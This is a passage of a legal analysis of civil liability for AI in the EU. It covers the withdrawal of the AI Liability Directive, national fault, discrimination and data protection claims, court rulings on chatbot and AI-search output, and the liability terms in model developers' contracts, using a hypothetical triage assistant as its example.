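The German law professor Philipp Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's approach half-hearted. He first circulated the paper within two months of the proposals, and Belgium later took its objection about rubber-stamping from him. In his view, the plans relied on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions, and the two directives were poorly coordinated. He wanted a single regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and he regarded the contrast between a fault-based directive and a strict-liability one as a fiction. That last point has some merit, because a court that asks what safety the public may expect of a triage assistant will often look at what a competent manufacturer could have achieved, which is close to asking whether the company was careless.

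Hacker also objected to borrowing the category of high-risk systems from the AI Act. Regulators use it for systems that may harm society, but a system with little effect on society can still seriously harm one person. Belgium made a similar point when it asked why victims of low-risk systems should have less protection.

His alternative divided high-risk systems by whether the harm they do is ever acceptable. Self-driving cars and medical AI should not harm anyone, so those responsible for them should be strictly liable. Credit scoring necessarily disadvantages some applicants, so claimants should get only rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation. The triage assistant would come under the strict rule. The line is harder to draw than these examples suggest, because triage also makes some people wait, but the asthma patient's complaint is that the assistant ranked him wrongly.

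Hacker proposed applying the high-risk rules, including liability, to base models only when companies use them for specific high-risk purposes. The developer of the model in the triage assistant would not face the same rules when that model is used in a program that drafts birthday cards. This seems a sensible way to limit liability, but it leaves open how the developer and the software company should share it.

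### The 2024 study for Parliament

At the request of Parliament's legal affairs committee, Hacker reviewed the Commission's impact assessment. The review, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, published in September 2024 by Parliament's research service, found that the Commission had not explored all the options and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, the neglected options included a regulation instead of a directive and strict liability with capped compensation. The criticism is partly fair. The Commission did consider strict liability, but only combined with easier proof and, possibly, compulsory insurance. A cap might have met the objections of some businesses that found strict liability disproportionate.

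The study proposed extending the directive beyond the AI Act's high-risk list to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems. Self-driving cars, for example, can injure people but are largely outside the Act's high-risk rules because other EU laws cover them. Hacker also wanted to include practices the Act prohibits. The 2022 draft had left them out, so a victim of a banned system could have found it harder to obtain evidence than a victim of a lawful high-risk one.

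It is less certain how far this would have reached a developer that sells only a model. The official summary of the study refers to general-purpose AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, while Noerr's *AI Liability Directive study of the EU Parliament on AI liability* reports that the directive could also adopt the AI Act's term "general-purpose AI model". Including models would have helped the asthma patient much more, because a court could then have used Article 3 to order the developer to produce the evaluations that the AI Act already requires it to document for the authorities. He could have compared the results for the model alone with those for the finished assistant. The presumption of causation would still have required a breach of a duty that protected him, so the wider scope would have done little to help him prove causation unless legislators also listed such duties for developers.

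The study also looked at losses that the revised Product Liability Directive leaves out. As LexBlog reports, Hacker proposed that the second directive should cover:

- discrimination;
- violations of personality rights and other fundamental rights;
- damage to property used professionally;
- pure economic loss;
- effects on the environment and the climate.

The Commission's draft already allowed claims for any damage that national law compensates, but countries differ widely in what they compensate, and pure economic loss is often hard to recover. An EU list could have given the rejected job applicant and the hospital the same starting point in every member state. It would also have harmonised the law of damages, which the Commission had deliberately avoided. Environmental effects fit least well, because a compensation claim normally needs an injured person who can show a loss.

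The study discussed a mixture of strict and fault liability. A cap would have made the strict part easier to insure, but its design matters for a widely used model, as it did in Parliament's 2020 draft. If the cap limited total compensation for one flaw, each victim would get less the more people the flaw injured, so the cap would work worst where a base model does the most harm.

Hacker's most ambitious idea was to turn the directive into a software liability regulation. According to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, he argued that national versions would otherwise diverge, and that EU product safety law had already moved from directives to regulations. The rules would also have covered software without AI, since conventional programs can be complex too. If a hospital's scheduling software lost a referral, for example, a court would not have had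 to decide whether the program counted as AI before deciding who pays.

It would also have made the proposal far larger when many governments doubted they wanted even the smaller one. The study offered a more coherent law but did little to build a majority for it. Denmark opposed both the wider scope and anything stronger than a rebuttable presumption, and asked for a directive limited to high-risk systems. It feared that suppliers of harmless software would have to pay for safeguards meant for dangerous systems.

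### The governments' objections

France said that at a meeting on 17 May 2024 most member states had expressed major reservations about continuing the negotiations. It opposed resuming them, arguing that French judges could already order parties to produce evidence and presume a causal link, and that the revised Product Liability Directive now covered AI. It also questioned whether a directive that left out the developers of the most capable models would be useful.

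Fourteen governments sent comments that October, and their objections conflicted. Belgium and Austria found the text too complicated for the small relief it offered victims. The Netherlands supported the aim but thought the conditions would make claims harder to prove under Dutch law. The Czech Republic feared that fault-based AI rules would draw attention away from its national strict liability rules, which were better for victims. Italy could accept a rebuttable presumption as long as it did not become a hidden form of strict liability. Croatia accepted the presumption as drafted, and Lithuania wanted to keep it with fewer conditions.

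A simpler and stronger presumption might have satisfied the Netherlands and Belgium, but it would have worried Denmark and Italy and would not have won over France, which did not want the directive at all. Hungary, which chaired the Council's meetings at the time, proposed one anyway. Its proposal for the meeting of 11 November, the Council of the EU's *Discussion paper* (2024), would have made it much easier for courts to presume a link between the fault and the damage, according to Bertuzzi's *Low bar for causal link in AI-related damage claims on the table* (2024), which also reported that France was leading an effort to stop the directive. At the meeting, several governments questioned the directive's added value, according to MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*.

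### The withdrawal

On 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted its work programme for the year and listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

Industry associations welcomed the decision, arguing that the revised Product Liability Directive and national law already covered AI and that a second set of rules would add cost and uncertainty. Parliament's internal market committee sided with the opponents by 32 votes to 15. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports a debate in which a Liberal member called the directive "profoundly unnecessary" and said that stakeholders knew of no case outside the existing law.

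That argument is weaker than it seems. National fault law covers almost any careless injury in principle, but the Commission was concerned that victims could not prove their claims. The lack of decided cases is also weak evidence, because people who cannot find out what went wrong seldom sue. The critics had a stronger case that the directive's benefits would be modest. It would not have helped the asthma patient much against the software company, which he could sue under the product liability rules, or against the developer, whose evidence it gave him no way to obtain. It would have been most useful against deployers and for losses outside product liability law.

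Axel Voss, who led the legal affairs committee's work on the directive, defended it as a way to harmonise 27 national laws. It would have done so only in part, since the draft left the definitions of fault and damage to each country and allowed national rules more favourable to victims. After the Commission announced the withdrawal, Voss accused it of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit large technology companies. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also opposed the withdrawal. His political group had supported the directive because it strengthened consumers' position in disputes. Consumer groups warned that people harmed by AI would again have to prove the fault of companies whose systems they could not inspect.

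There are three main explanations for the withdrawal. The official one, deadlock, has the best documentary support. France's opposition and other governments' doubts date from 2024, well before the announcement. A directive of this kind needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so it could not have passed if the majority that France described had held firm. But governments with reservations about continuing talks might still have voted for a final text, and some were asking for a better directive rather than none. Neither the Council nor Parliament had yet adopted a position. Agreement was unlikely in early 2025, but nobody had tested whether governments would accept a much simpler text.

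The Commission's wish to simplify EU law helps to explain why it did not try to rescue the directive. The same work programme promised to cut red tape and dropped dozens of other proposals. Commission staff were still updating the directive's text in July 2024, but a new Commission took office that December. Given its aim of simplifying the law, it had little reason to spend years on an unpopular directive, and the Council's resistance seems to have made the directive easy to drop.

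The case that US pressure caused the withdrawal rests mainly on timing. On the day the Commission adopted its work programme, the American vice president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the EU was loosening its rules under American pressure. Her denial proves little, but the Commission would have needed more than a day to write the programme, and the governments' objections predated the new American administration. Washington's hostility to European technology rules may have made the decision more welcome in Brussels, but there is no good evidence that it caused the decision.

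The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal before the Court of Justice. In 2015 the court held that the Commission may withdraw a proposal as long as the Council has not acted on it, but must explain why and, if challenged, back its reasons with convincing evidence. The governments' written comments would have supplied much of that evidence, and the internal market committee's vote would have made it awkward for Parliament to argue that agreement was close. On 3 December 2025 the legal affairs committee decided not to sue, so the withdrawal stands. A patient who accuses a hospital or a model developer of carelessness must therefore rely on whatever help with evidence their own country's courts provide.

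## 2025 and 2026: claims under national fault law, equality law and data protection law

Now that the proposed AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn, victims who get no help from product liability law have to rely on older rules. Under national fault law, a patient can sue a hospital for carelessness and, in some countries, a company can sue over purely financial loss. Equality law helps job applicants rejected by a biased recruitment tool. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people claim compensation for harm caused by unlawful use of their data. Under these rules, the victim's first claim is usually against the organisation that used the AI system, even if the flaw came from the base model.

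### What a broken safety rule proves

National courts differ on what follows when a defendant breaks a safety rule. In France, Articles 1240 and 1241 of the Civil Code oblige anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and breaking a legal duty is a fault in itself. Claimants need not show that the legislature wrote the rule to protect people like them. They can also recover financial losses without having been injured, as long as the losses are certain and follow directly from the fault.

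German law is more selective. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code compensates careless injury to certain interests, such as health and property, and courts applying it treat safety rules as evidence of what a careful person would have done. Section 823(2) makes the breach of a rule itself a ground for compensation, but only if the claim meets the test of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, the rule must serve at least partly to protect individuals against harm to a specific legal interest, and a damages claim must fit the general system of liability. Section 823(2) matters most to claimants who have lost only money, because section 823(1) does not protect money as such.

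Dutch law combines elements of both. Article 6:162 of the Civil Code treats breach of a statutory duty as unlawful, much as French law does. But under Article 6:163 the defendant owes nothing if the rule was not meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

Suppose the developer of the model in the triage assistant knew about the asthma error and told nobody, and the hospital later had to re-examine a month's patients. The hospital has no contract with the developer. A French court would ask whether the developer broke its duty to document the model's limitations and whether the silence directly caused the costs. A German or Dutch court would also ask whether that duty is meant to protect hospitals from such costs. This is doubtful because developers owe the information to the companies that build systems, and hospitals benefit only indirectly.

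### Whether the AI Act protects individuals

Scholars disagree about which of the AI Act's duties pass the German test. The Wolters Kluwer analysis argues that two duties of model developers do, the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. It reasons that authorities cannot check every developer, even if people can complain to them, so claims by rightholders would make the rules more effective. This reasoning applies equally to safety duties, but it is harder to show that those duties protect particular individuals. Copyright belongs to identifiable people, and the Act's preamble mentions them as beneficiaries of the summary. The analysis also considers claims under German unfair competition law, which would mainly help competitors, since consumers cannot claim damages under it for this type of breach.

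The Court of Justice has given mixed signals on whether people can sue when EU rules are broken, as Bauermeister and Schwamberger (2025) point out in *Private Enforcement im Digitalen Binnenmarkt*. In 2002 it let a fruit trader sue a competitor for breaking EU labelling rules, reasoning that private lawsuits would make the rules more effective. It was more cautious in 2017, when a German woman with faulty breast implants had sued TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The court held that EU rules on medical devices were meant to protect patients but did not themselves give her a claim against the certifier, and left the question to national law. In 2023, in a case against Mercedes-Benz, it held that EU rules on approving vehicles also protect the individual buyer of a car with an illegal emissions device, and that member states must give the buyer a right to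 compensation.

In the Mercedes-Benz case, the certificate of conformity supplied with each car connected the manufacturer to the buyer. A hospital that buys a triage assistant with a false declaration of conformity is in a similar position to the car buyer. The asthma patient has never seen the declaration, so his position is closer to that of the woman with the implants.

The strongest argument against treating the Act as a source of damages claims is that it has no compensation clause, although the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, both have one. The Commission intended a separate directive to deal with compensation. In favour of such claims, the Act's stated aims include protecting health and fundamental rights, and it leaves existing national remedies untouched. In a case about false AI answers, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional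 courts, held that the Act adds only a complaint procedure to the remedies that national law already offers. It did not decide whether particular duties might support a claim under section 823(2).

It is safer to use the Act's duties and the related technical standards only as benchmarks for judging fault under national law, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes them. That is enough for the asthma patient, because section 823(1) covers his injury. Whether people who have lost only money can claim should probably depend on whom the breached duty protects. For example, the deployer's duty to stop using a dangerous system protects the people exposed to it, while the duty to register a system in the EU database mainly serves the public and the authorities.

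### Why the hospital is easier to sue

The patient would usually find it simpler to sue the hospital than the model developer. The Act gives the hospital a detailed list of duties, and some breaches are easy to document. For example, a few staff records may prove that the hospital trained no one. The patient also knows the hospital, has his medical file, and can call the nurse as a witness.

No comparable list exists for the developer. The Act does not require the model to be accurate, so the patient would have to persuade a court that a careful developer would have found and corrected the error about asthma. He would need the developer's internal tests to do this, and no EU rule gives him access to them in a fault claim. He would then have to show that the software company would have received better information and acted on it, and that the nurse would have decided differently as a result.

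Medical law can add to the difference. Section 630h of the German Civil Code presumes that a gross treatment error caused the patient's injury if that kind of error could have caused it. Sending home a man who could hardly speak would probably count as a gross error, and the hospital would then have to prove that it did not cause the injury. The rule does not apply to the developer because it did not treat the patient.

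Public hospitals in France may have to compensate patients even if they did nothing wrong. Since 2003 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, has held them liable for injuries caused by defective equipment. The Court of Justice accepted this rule in 2011, in a case about a heated mattress that burned a boy during an operation, on condition that victims can still sue the manufacturer. A triage assistant that is a medical device could well count as equipment. The hospital would then pay for an error in the underlying model and try to recover the money from the software company. French private clinics are generally liable for such products only if they were careless, so a patient's claim could depend on whether the hospital was public or private.

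### Where this argument is weaker

If a hospital followed the instructions, trained its nurses and monitored the ratings, and the instructions did not mention asthma, a court may find that it did all one could expect. The hospital may then owe nothing under fault law, but an injured patient can still shift the loss to the software company by bringing a strict liability claim. If a careful hospital uses an assistant that puts no one in danger and only wastes patients' money, the patients may have nobody they can successfully sue.

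Even a careless hospital is liable only for harm that its carelessness caused. Perfect supervision would catch an absurd rating, such as a two-day wait for a man who can hardly speak, but not a rating that looks reasonable to a trained nurse. If the error was obvious, the hospital pays partly for its own failure to notice it. The outcome is least fair when the hospital made a minor mistake, the model made a large one, and the patient can prove only the hospital's.

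Fault law can also reach companies higher up the chain. In a 1968 case about a contaminated vaccine that had killed a farmer's chickens, the German Federal Court of Justice held that once a claimant proves that a defective product injured them or damaged their property, the manufacturer must show that it was not at fault. German manufacturers must also monitor their products after sale and warn of dangers. A court could easily apply these rules to the software company, and perhaps to a developer that knew of the asthma error and said nothing. The rules also cover business property, which the Product Liability Directive excludes.

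The developer's documentation duties are also useful to claimants and, unlike most of the deployer's duties, they already apply. A developer that hid a known limitation from its customers may therefore have broken the law already. A court can already use the Act's future duties on deployers as a guide to what a careful hospital would do, but the hospital cannot yet have broken them.

The patient has another argument against the developer under French law. Since 2006 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, has allowed someone outside a contract to treat a breach of it as a fault if the breach harmed him. If the developer promised the software company full information about the model's weaknesses and did not supply it, the patient could rely on that breach. Since July 2024, however, the court's commercial chamber has allowed defendants to apply the contract's liability limits to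 such outsiders, so a cap in the developer's contract might also limit the patient's claim.

### Bias, the clearest case

Discrimination is the clearest example of how a deployer can end up paying for a flaw in a model. EU directives prohibit discrimination at work on grounds of sex, race or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services sold to the public, EU law covers only race or ethnic origin and sex, so an older person whom a credit-scoring tool treats unfairly because of age has to rely on national law.

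An employer can be liable for discrimination without being at fault. In a 1990 case about a Dutch employer that had refused to hire a pregnant woman, the Court of Justice held that where a country uses civil liability to punish discrimination, any breach is enough, without proof of fault. In 1997 it confirmed that German law could not make compensation depend on fault. An employer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it bought the recruitment tool in good faith or that the software company promised the tool was fair.

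Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women with similar qualifications. It never sees the applicants' sex, but the underlying model gives lower scores to CVs with career breaks. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, because a neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A rejected woman who can present these figures has probably established a presumption of discrimination, which the employer must then rebut. The employer can argue that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, but this will be difficult if nobody at the company can explain why the model marks down career breaks. In a 1989 case about a Danish pay system that nobody outside the company could understand, the Court of Justice held that once women had shown that their average pay was lower than men's, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

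The applicant's main difficulty is getting the figures, because she knows only about her own rejection. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that EU law does not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may take into account an employer's refusal to give any information. Trade unions and equality bodies, the public institutions that support victims of discrimination, may be better able than a single applicant to collect evidence from many people.

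The amounts are also modest. In Germany, an applicant who would not have got the job even without the discrimination can claim at most three months' pay for non-material harm, and usually has to claim in writing within two months. German law still requires fault for compensation of financial losses, and although it presumes fault, this requirement is hard to reconcile with the court's case law. A single award is a small expense for a large employer, but a flaw that affects thousands of applicants could cost much more, especially if a union or association helps them to claim.

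The software company and the model developer are usually not sued, because the duty not to discriminate in hiring falls on the employer. By contrast, an American court in July 2024 allowed a rejected applicant to sue the software maker Workday as an agent of the employers that used its tools. The EU directives have no express rule allowing such a claim. An applicant could still sue the supplier under national fault law, but she would have to prove that it was careless and, in Germany, also that it infringed a protected interest of hers.

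Likewise, if the hospital's triage assistant underrates women's symptoms, a woman who waits too long has a discrimination claim against the hospital even if she recovers fully. Lee and colleagues found bias in some older models, which makes such claims plausible.

### Damages under data protection law

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers damage because a company or public body has broken the regulation. The damage can be financial or non-material, such as distress or lost control over personal data. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the claimant must prove damage and a causal link to the breach, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The court also presumes fault, so the defendant must prove that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage.

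Compensation is often small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered claims by Facebook users after outsiders had collected their data from the site. It held that losing control of the data was damage in itself, but suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation.

Liability falls mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the triage assistant, that is the hospital. The software company is usually a processor, which handles the data on the hospital's behalf, and the model developer may be a further processor working under the software company. A processor is liable only if it breaks the duties the GDPR places on processors or departs from the controller's instructions. If several of these organisations are responsible for the same damage, they are jointly liable and can claim contributions from one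 another.

The developer becomes a controller when it uses personal data for its own purposes, for example by training its next model on the hospital's queries or collecting data from the internet. A consumer chatbot's operator is generally a controller for the answers it produces about people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in December 2024 that a company deploying someone else's model should make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it unlawfully. Unlawful training by the developer can therefore become a compliance problem for the hospital.

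Responsibility moved in the other direction in two decisions on credit scoring. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Schufa, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. Schufa argued that the bank made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Schufa therefore had to comply with the strict rules on automated decisions, even though it did not itself refuse anyone a loan.

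If the nurse merely copied the assistant's rating, the asthma patient could argue that the rating was a decision in the same sense. Verfassungsblog similarly suggested, based on the Schufa ruling, that courts could have narrowed the exclusion for human assessments in the abandoned directive. But Schufa was a controller because it calculated scores for its own business. A software company that rates patients only on the hospital's instructions is not a controller, so responsibility would return to the hospital.

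In February 2025 the court ruled in a case about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, whose credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the competent court, which would weigh her interests against the company's. A patient could use this right to learn which of his measurements the assistant used. The right covers only automated decisions about him, so it does not replace the disclosure rules that the Commission withdrew, but he can make the request before he sues anyone.

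Article 82 adds less when the harm is an injury. The patient could argue that a dangerously wrong rating breaches the duty to keep personal data accurate, but a court may treat that as a reworded medical negligence claim. The Product Liability Directive would usually give him an easier claim.

### Who answers for AI output

European courts have begun to decide who is responsible for a model's output, mostly in cases about reputation or copyright. In February 2024, the regional court in Kiel ruled against a business information portal whose software had assigned a register notice to the wrong company and announced that the company faced deletion for lack of assets. The portal argued that the process was fully automated, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to publish the results as its own content.

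The first German ruling on a chatbot's false statement came on 23 September from LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, had posted on the platform X that the campaign group Campact got a large part of its income from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI gave the court no evidence to the contrary. The court issued a preliminary injunction prohibiting the claim. It reasoned that users would take the post as fact, partly because Grok described its statements as fact-based, and that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on its account. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* identifies the parties, whose names the published decision omits.

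Two German cases concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that an incorrect summary could in principle be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. The facts were clearer in the Munich case. When someone searched for a local publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered "Yes" and linked two publishing companies to other firms' subscription traps. Its first source, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

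Search engines in Germany normally have to act only after learning of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026 LG München I refused to extend this protection to Google's AI overview, which had combined several sources into a statement that appeared in none of them. The publishers could not sue the operators of those websites, because the operators had never made the claim. If Google was not responsible either, the victims would often have no remedy. Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers, but the court held that a user's ability to check does not excuse a false statement. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

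The Munich court's reasoning about checking matters beyond search engines. Many system providers tell users to verify every answer. This warning may affect a claim by a user who ignored it, but it is a weak defence against a claim by someone else harmed by the answer.

A copyright case addressed whether the company or the user is responsible for a model's output. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the music rights society GEMA sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were, with web search switched off. OpenAI argued that the user produced the output. On 11 November 2025 the court held that the companies controlled it, because they had chosen the training data, trained the models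 and were responsible for the models having memorised the lyrics. A user who deliberately provokes an output might become responsible for it, the court said, but one who asks a simple question does not. The court also held that OpenAI owed damages in principle because it had been at least negligent. The case then went to the Munich court of appeal.

In the same month, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, whose image generator had sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks. The judge found only very limited trademark infringement but rejected the argument that users were responsible for the watermarks, reasoning that Stability controlled the training data. In a dispute between a publisher and Google, a Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice whether a chatbot's provider infringes copyright when an answer to a user's prompt contains text from a press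 article.

In the German chatbot and search cases, the company that offered the service also controlled the model, so the courts did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate system provider. If an online shop runs a customer chatbot on another company's model and the chatbot falsely accuses a rival of fraud, the Hamburg court's reasoning fits a claim against the shop, which presents the answers on its own site. The GEMA judgment's emphasis on training and architecture fits a claim against the developer. The Google judgment could support a claim against either, because it relied both on Google's decision to offer the feature and on its influence over the algorithms.

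German law does not require proof of fault for an injunction, so the rival could probably obtain one against the shop. Damages would require at least negligence, and a shop that removed the statement promptly might owe nothing. These rulings therefore establish more clearly who must stop an AI system from repeating a false statement than who must pay for the harm it has already caused.

### National laws and the cost of differences

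Italy was the first member state to adopt a general AI law. Law 132 of 23 September 2025 entered into force in October and gave the government twelve months from then to issue detailed rules. These are to include protections for injured people in civil liability cases, such as specific rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk classes and duties. If the government uses this power fully, Italian claimants could receive help similar to that in the proposal the Commission withdrew, while claimants in neighbouring countries would not.

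Under the same law, AI in health care only supports medical decisions, which always remain with medical professionals. This protects patients from decisions made by a machine, but it also makes it easier to blame the hospital and its staff when they follow bad advice from an AI system.

Older national rules differ just as much. Under Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code, a person who causes damage through a dangerous activity is liable unless they prove that they took all suitable precautions. French law makes the guardian of a thing strictly liable for the damage it causes. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the Cour de cassation allowed judges to distinguish the person who controls a thing's use from the one who controls its internal structure. This distinction could make the hospital liable for careless use of the triage assistant, and the software company or the developer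 liable for a flaw in the model, but it is uncertain whether software counts as a thing under this rule.

A developer whose model runs in products across Europe cannot choose the most convenient of these laws. For most injuries outside contracts, EU rules apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. Those rules do not cover claims over reputation, and the Munich court applied German law to Google because the overviews mainly addressed German-speaking users.

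Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, argues that withdrawing the directive has made the law more complicated, leaving companies with 27 sets of rules on disclosure, proof and causation. He expects start-ups to suffer most because they cannot afford lawyers in every country. He cites the 2020 study for Parliament, which found that differences in liability law lead companies to develop different products for different countries. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* warns that national decisions will shape AI liability and leave many victims with weak means of redress.

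National laws differ, but there is little evidence of what the differences cost. Nannini's paper analyses policy documents and does not measure how many companies delayed a product or left a market. The directive would have harmonised only part of the law, so a start-up would still have needed local legal advice. Verfassungsblog also makes this point and concludes that withdrawing the directive hurts victims more than businesses.

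Its example of diverging courts is also weaker than it looks, because the two cases concerned different laws and defendants. In 2014 the German Federal Court of Justice protected Schufa's scoring formula as a trade secret, while in 2020 a court in The Hague found that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life. The Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since set a common standard for explaining automated decisions, and the GDPR and the equality directives already give victims similar rights across the EU. The larger differences remain in ordinary fault law, on which the asthma patient's claim against the hospital depends.

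## 2025 and 2026: contracts and insurance between model developers and those who build on them

A company that loses money because of a flawed model can usually rely only on its contract, since product liability law does not cover its losses and fault-based liability law in countries such as Germany rarely does. The hospital that re-examined a month's patients would therefore rely on its purchase contract with the software company, and the software company on its contract with the model developer. OpenAI's customer agreement expressly gives outsiders no rights.

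The software company may want the developer to compensate it for its own losses, such as refunds to hospitals, and to contribute to whatever it has paid the asthma patient. The Product Liability Directive leaves the second claim, known as recourse, to national law, so the contract between the two companies largely decides how much the developer pays.

### The terms of three developers

Anthropic and OpenAI serve business customers in the EU through Irish companies, and Mistral AI is French. The table below compares standard terms from all three: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, and Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which cover models bought through a cloud company or a reseller. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same cap and the same exclusion of indirect losses in OpenAI's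 January 2026 version. "As is" means that the customer accepts the service with any faults it has. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of quality | None; "as is" | Service matches its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | Same as OpenAI |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event | Amount paid for the product concerned in the 12 months before the liability arose |
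| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including profits, revenue, data and the cost of a substitute | Indirect losses, including profits | Indirect losses, including profits, goodwill and data |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Death or injury through negligence, fraud |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
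| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its data or over forbidden uses | Claims over its own applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Claims over its own products, its data or a breach of the terms |

The warranty that OpenAI and Mistral AI give helps the software company only if the documentation covers what went wrong. If the documentation contains no accuracy figure for triage, a model that underrates asthma still matches it. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company's services are also "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment" of any health condition, although the terms include rules for ChatGPT for Healthcare. Customers who buy directly from Mistral AI seem to get less protection than those who buy through a cloud company. ConductAtlas quotes Mistral AI's direct terms, updated on 25 September 2026, which offer the products "as is" and without any warranty.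 The update also ended customers' right to object to a material change and keep the old terms for up to twelve months.

The cap depends on what the customer spends, which has little to do with the harm a flaw can cause. Suppose the software company paid the developer €60,000 over the past year and a court orders it to pay the asthma patient €3 million for lifelong care. The company can recover at most €60,000 from the developer, or 2% of the award. Under OpenAI's and Mistral AI's wording, the cap covers all claims together, so it stays the same even if five patients are injured. A new customer that has paid €5,000 a month for three months can recover only €15,000, even though a serious flaw may well appear in the first months of use. The developer could also argue that the patient's compensation is an indirect loss to the software company, which the contract excludes.

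The software company could argue that the cap does not apply to its right of recourse, because such a right between two companies liable to the same victim comes from national law, not the contract. This argument is stronger against OpenAI and Mistral AI, which limit their liability "under" the agreement or the terms. It would hardly work against Anthropic, whose clause covers any damages "arising out of or related to" the terms and expressly includes strict product liability.

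Mistral AI's exception for negligent injury could also let the software company recover more than the cap. The software company would argue that Mistral AI's negligence injured the patient, and Mistral AI would answer that the software company lost only money. The software company's reading seems better, since an exception for bodily injury would otherwise have little use in a contract between two companies. The software company would still have to prove negligence, which requires evidence that Mistral AI holds.

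### Indemnities that run the other way

The patient may sue the developer instead of the software company. If he wins €3 million, OpenAI's and Mistral AI's terms could require the software company to reimburse the developer, because it has promised to cover claims related to its own products. OpenAI exempts indemnities from its liability cap, and the cap in Mistral AI's terms for partners protects only Mistral AI. The software company might therefore owe the developer the whole award, even though the developer's model made the error. An arbitrator or a court might read the clause more narrowly, since it would make the software company pay for the developer's own carelessness. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, and a software company owes nothing under it if the company has kept to Anthropic's usage rules and its own data did not cause the claim.

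In return, the developers offer indemnities for intellectual property claims. Anthropic covers claims over its training data and the model's answers, and OpenAI's service terms extend its indemnity to answers. This protection is valuable after the Munich judgment that held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. It doesn't cover harm from a wrong triage rating, and even for copyright the exceptions are wide, because companies that build on a model routinely combine its answers with other products. OpenAI does not cover an answer that the customer has changed or combined with other companies' products, and Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from such a combination.

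OpenAI's terms for AI agents likewise make customers responsible for supervising the agents and for what the agents do on their behalf. Banks may not cover the losses either. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses. The Product Liability Directive does not cover this kind of financial loss, so it will usually fall on the customer unless consumer or payments law provides otherwise.

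Developers have also started to write the AI Act into their contracts. Under Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), the company is not the provider of anything its customers build and does not supply high-risk systems. It promises to answer sufficiently precise requests for information about a model's limitations within fourteen days, barring exceptional circumstances and subject to the protection of its trade secrets. Customers must report serious incidents to Mistral AI within 48 hours. The software company behind the triage assistant would therefore have to tell the developer about the asthma patient, which the Act does not require. None of these clauses sets a separate sum for late or incomplete information, so the ordinary liability cap presumably applies.

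### Models under open licences

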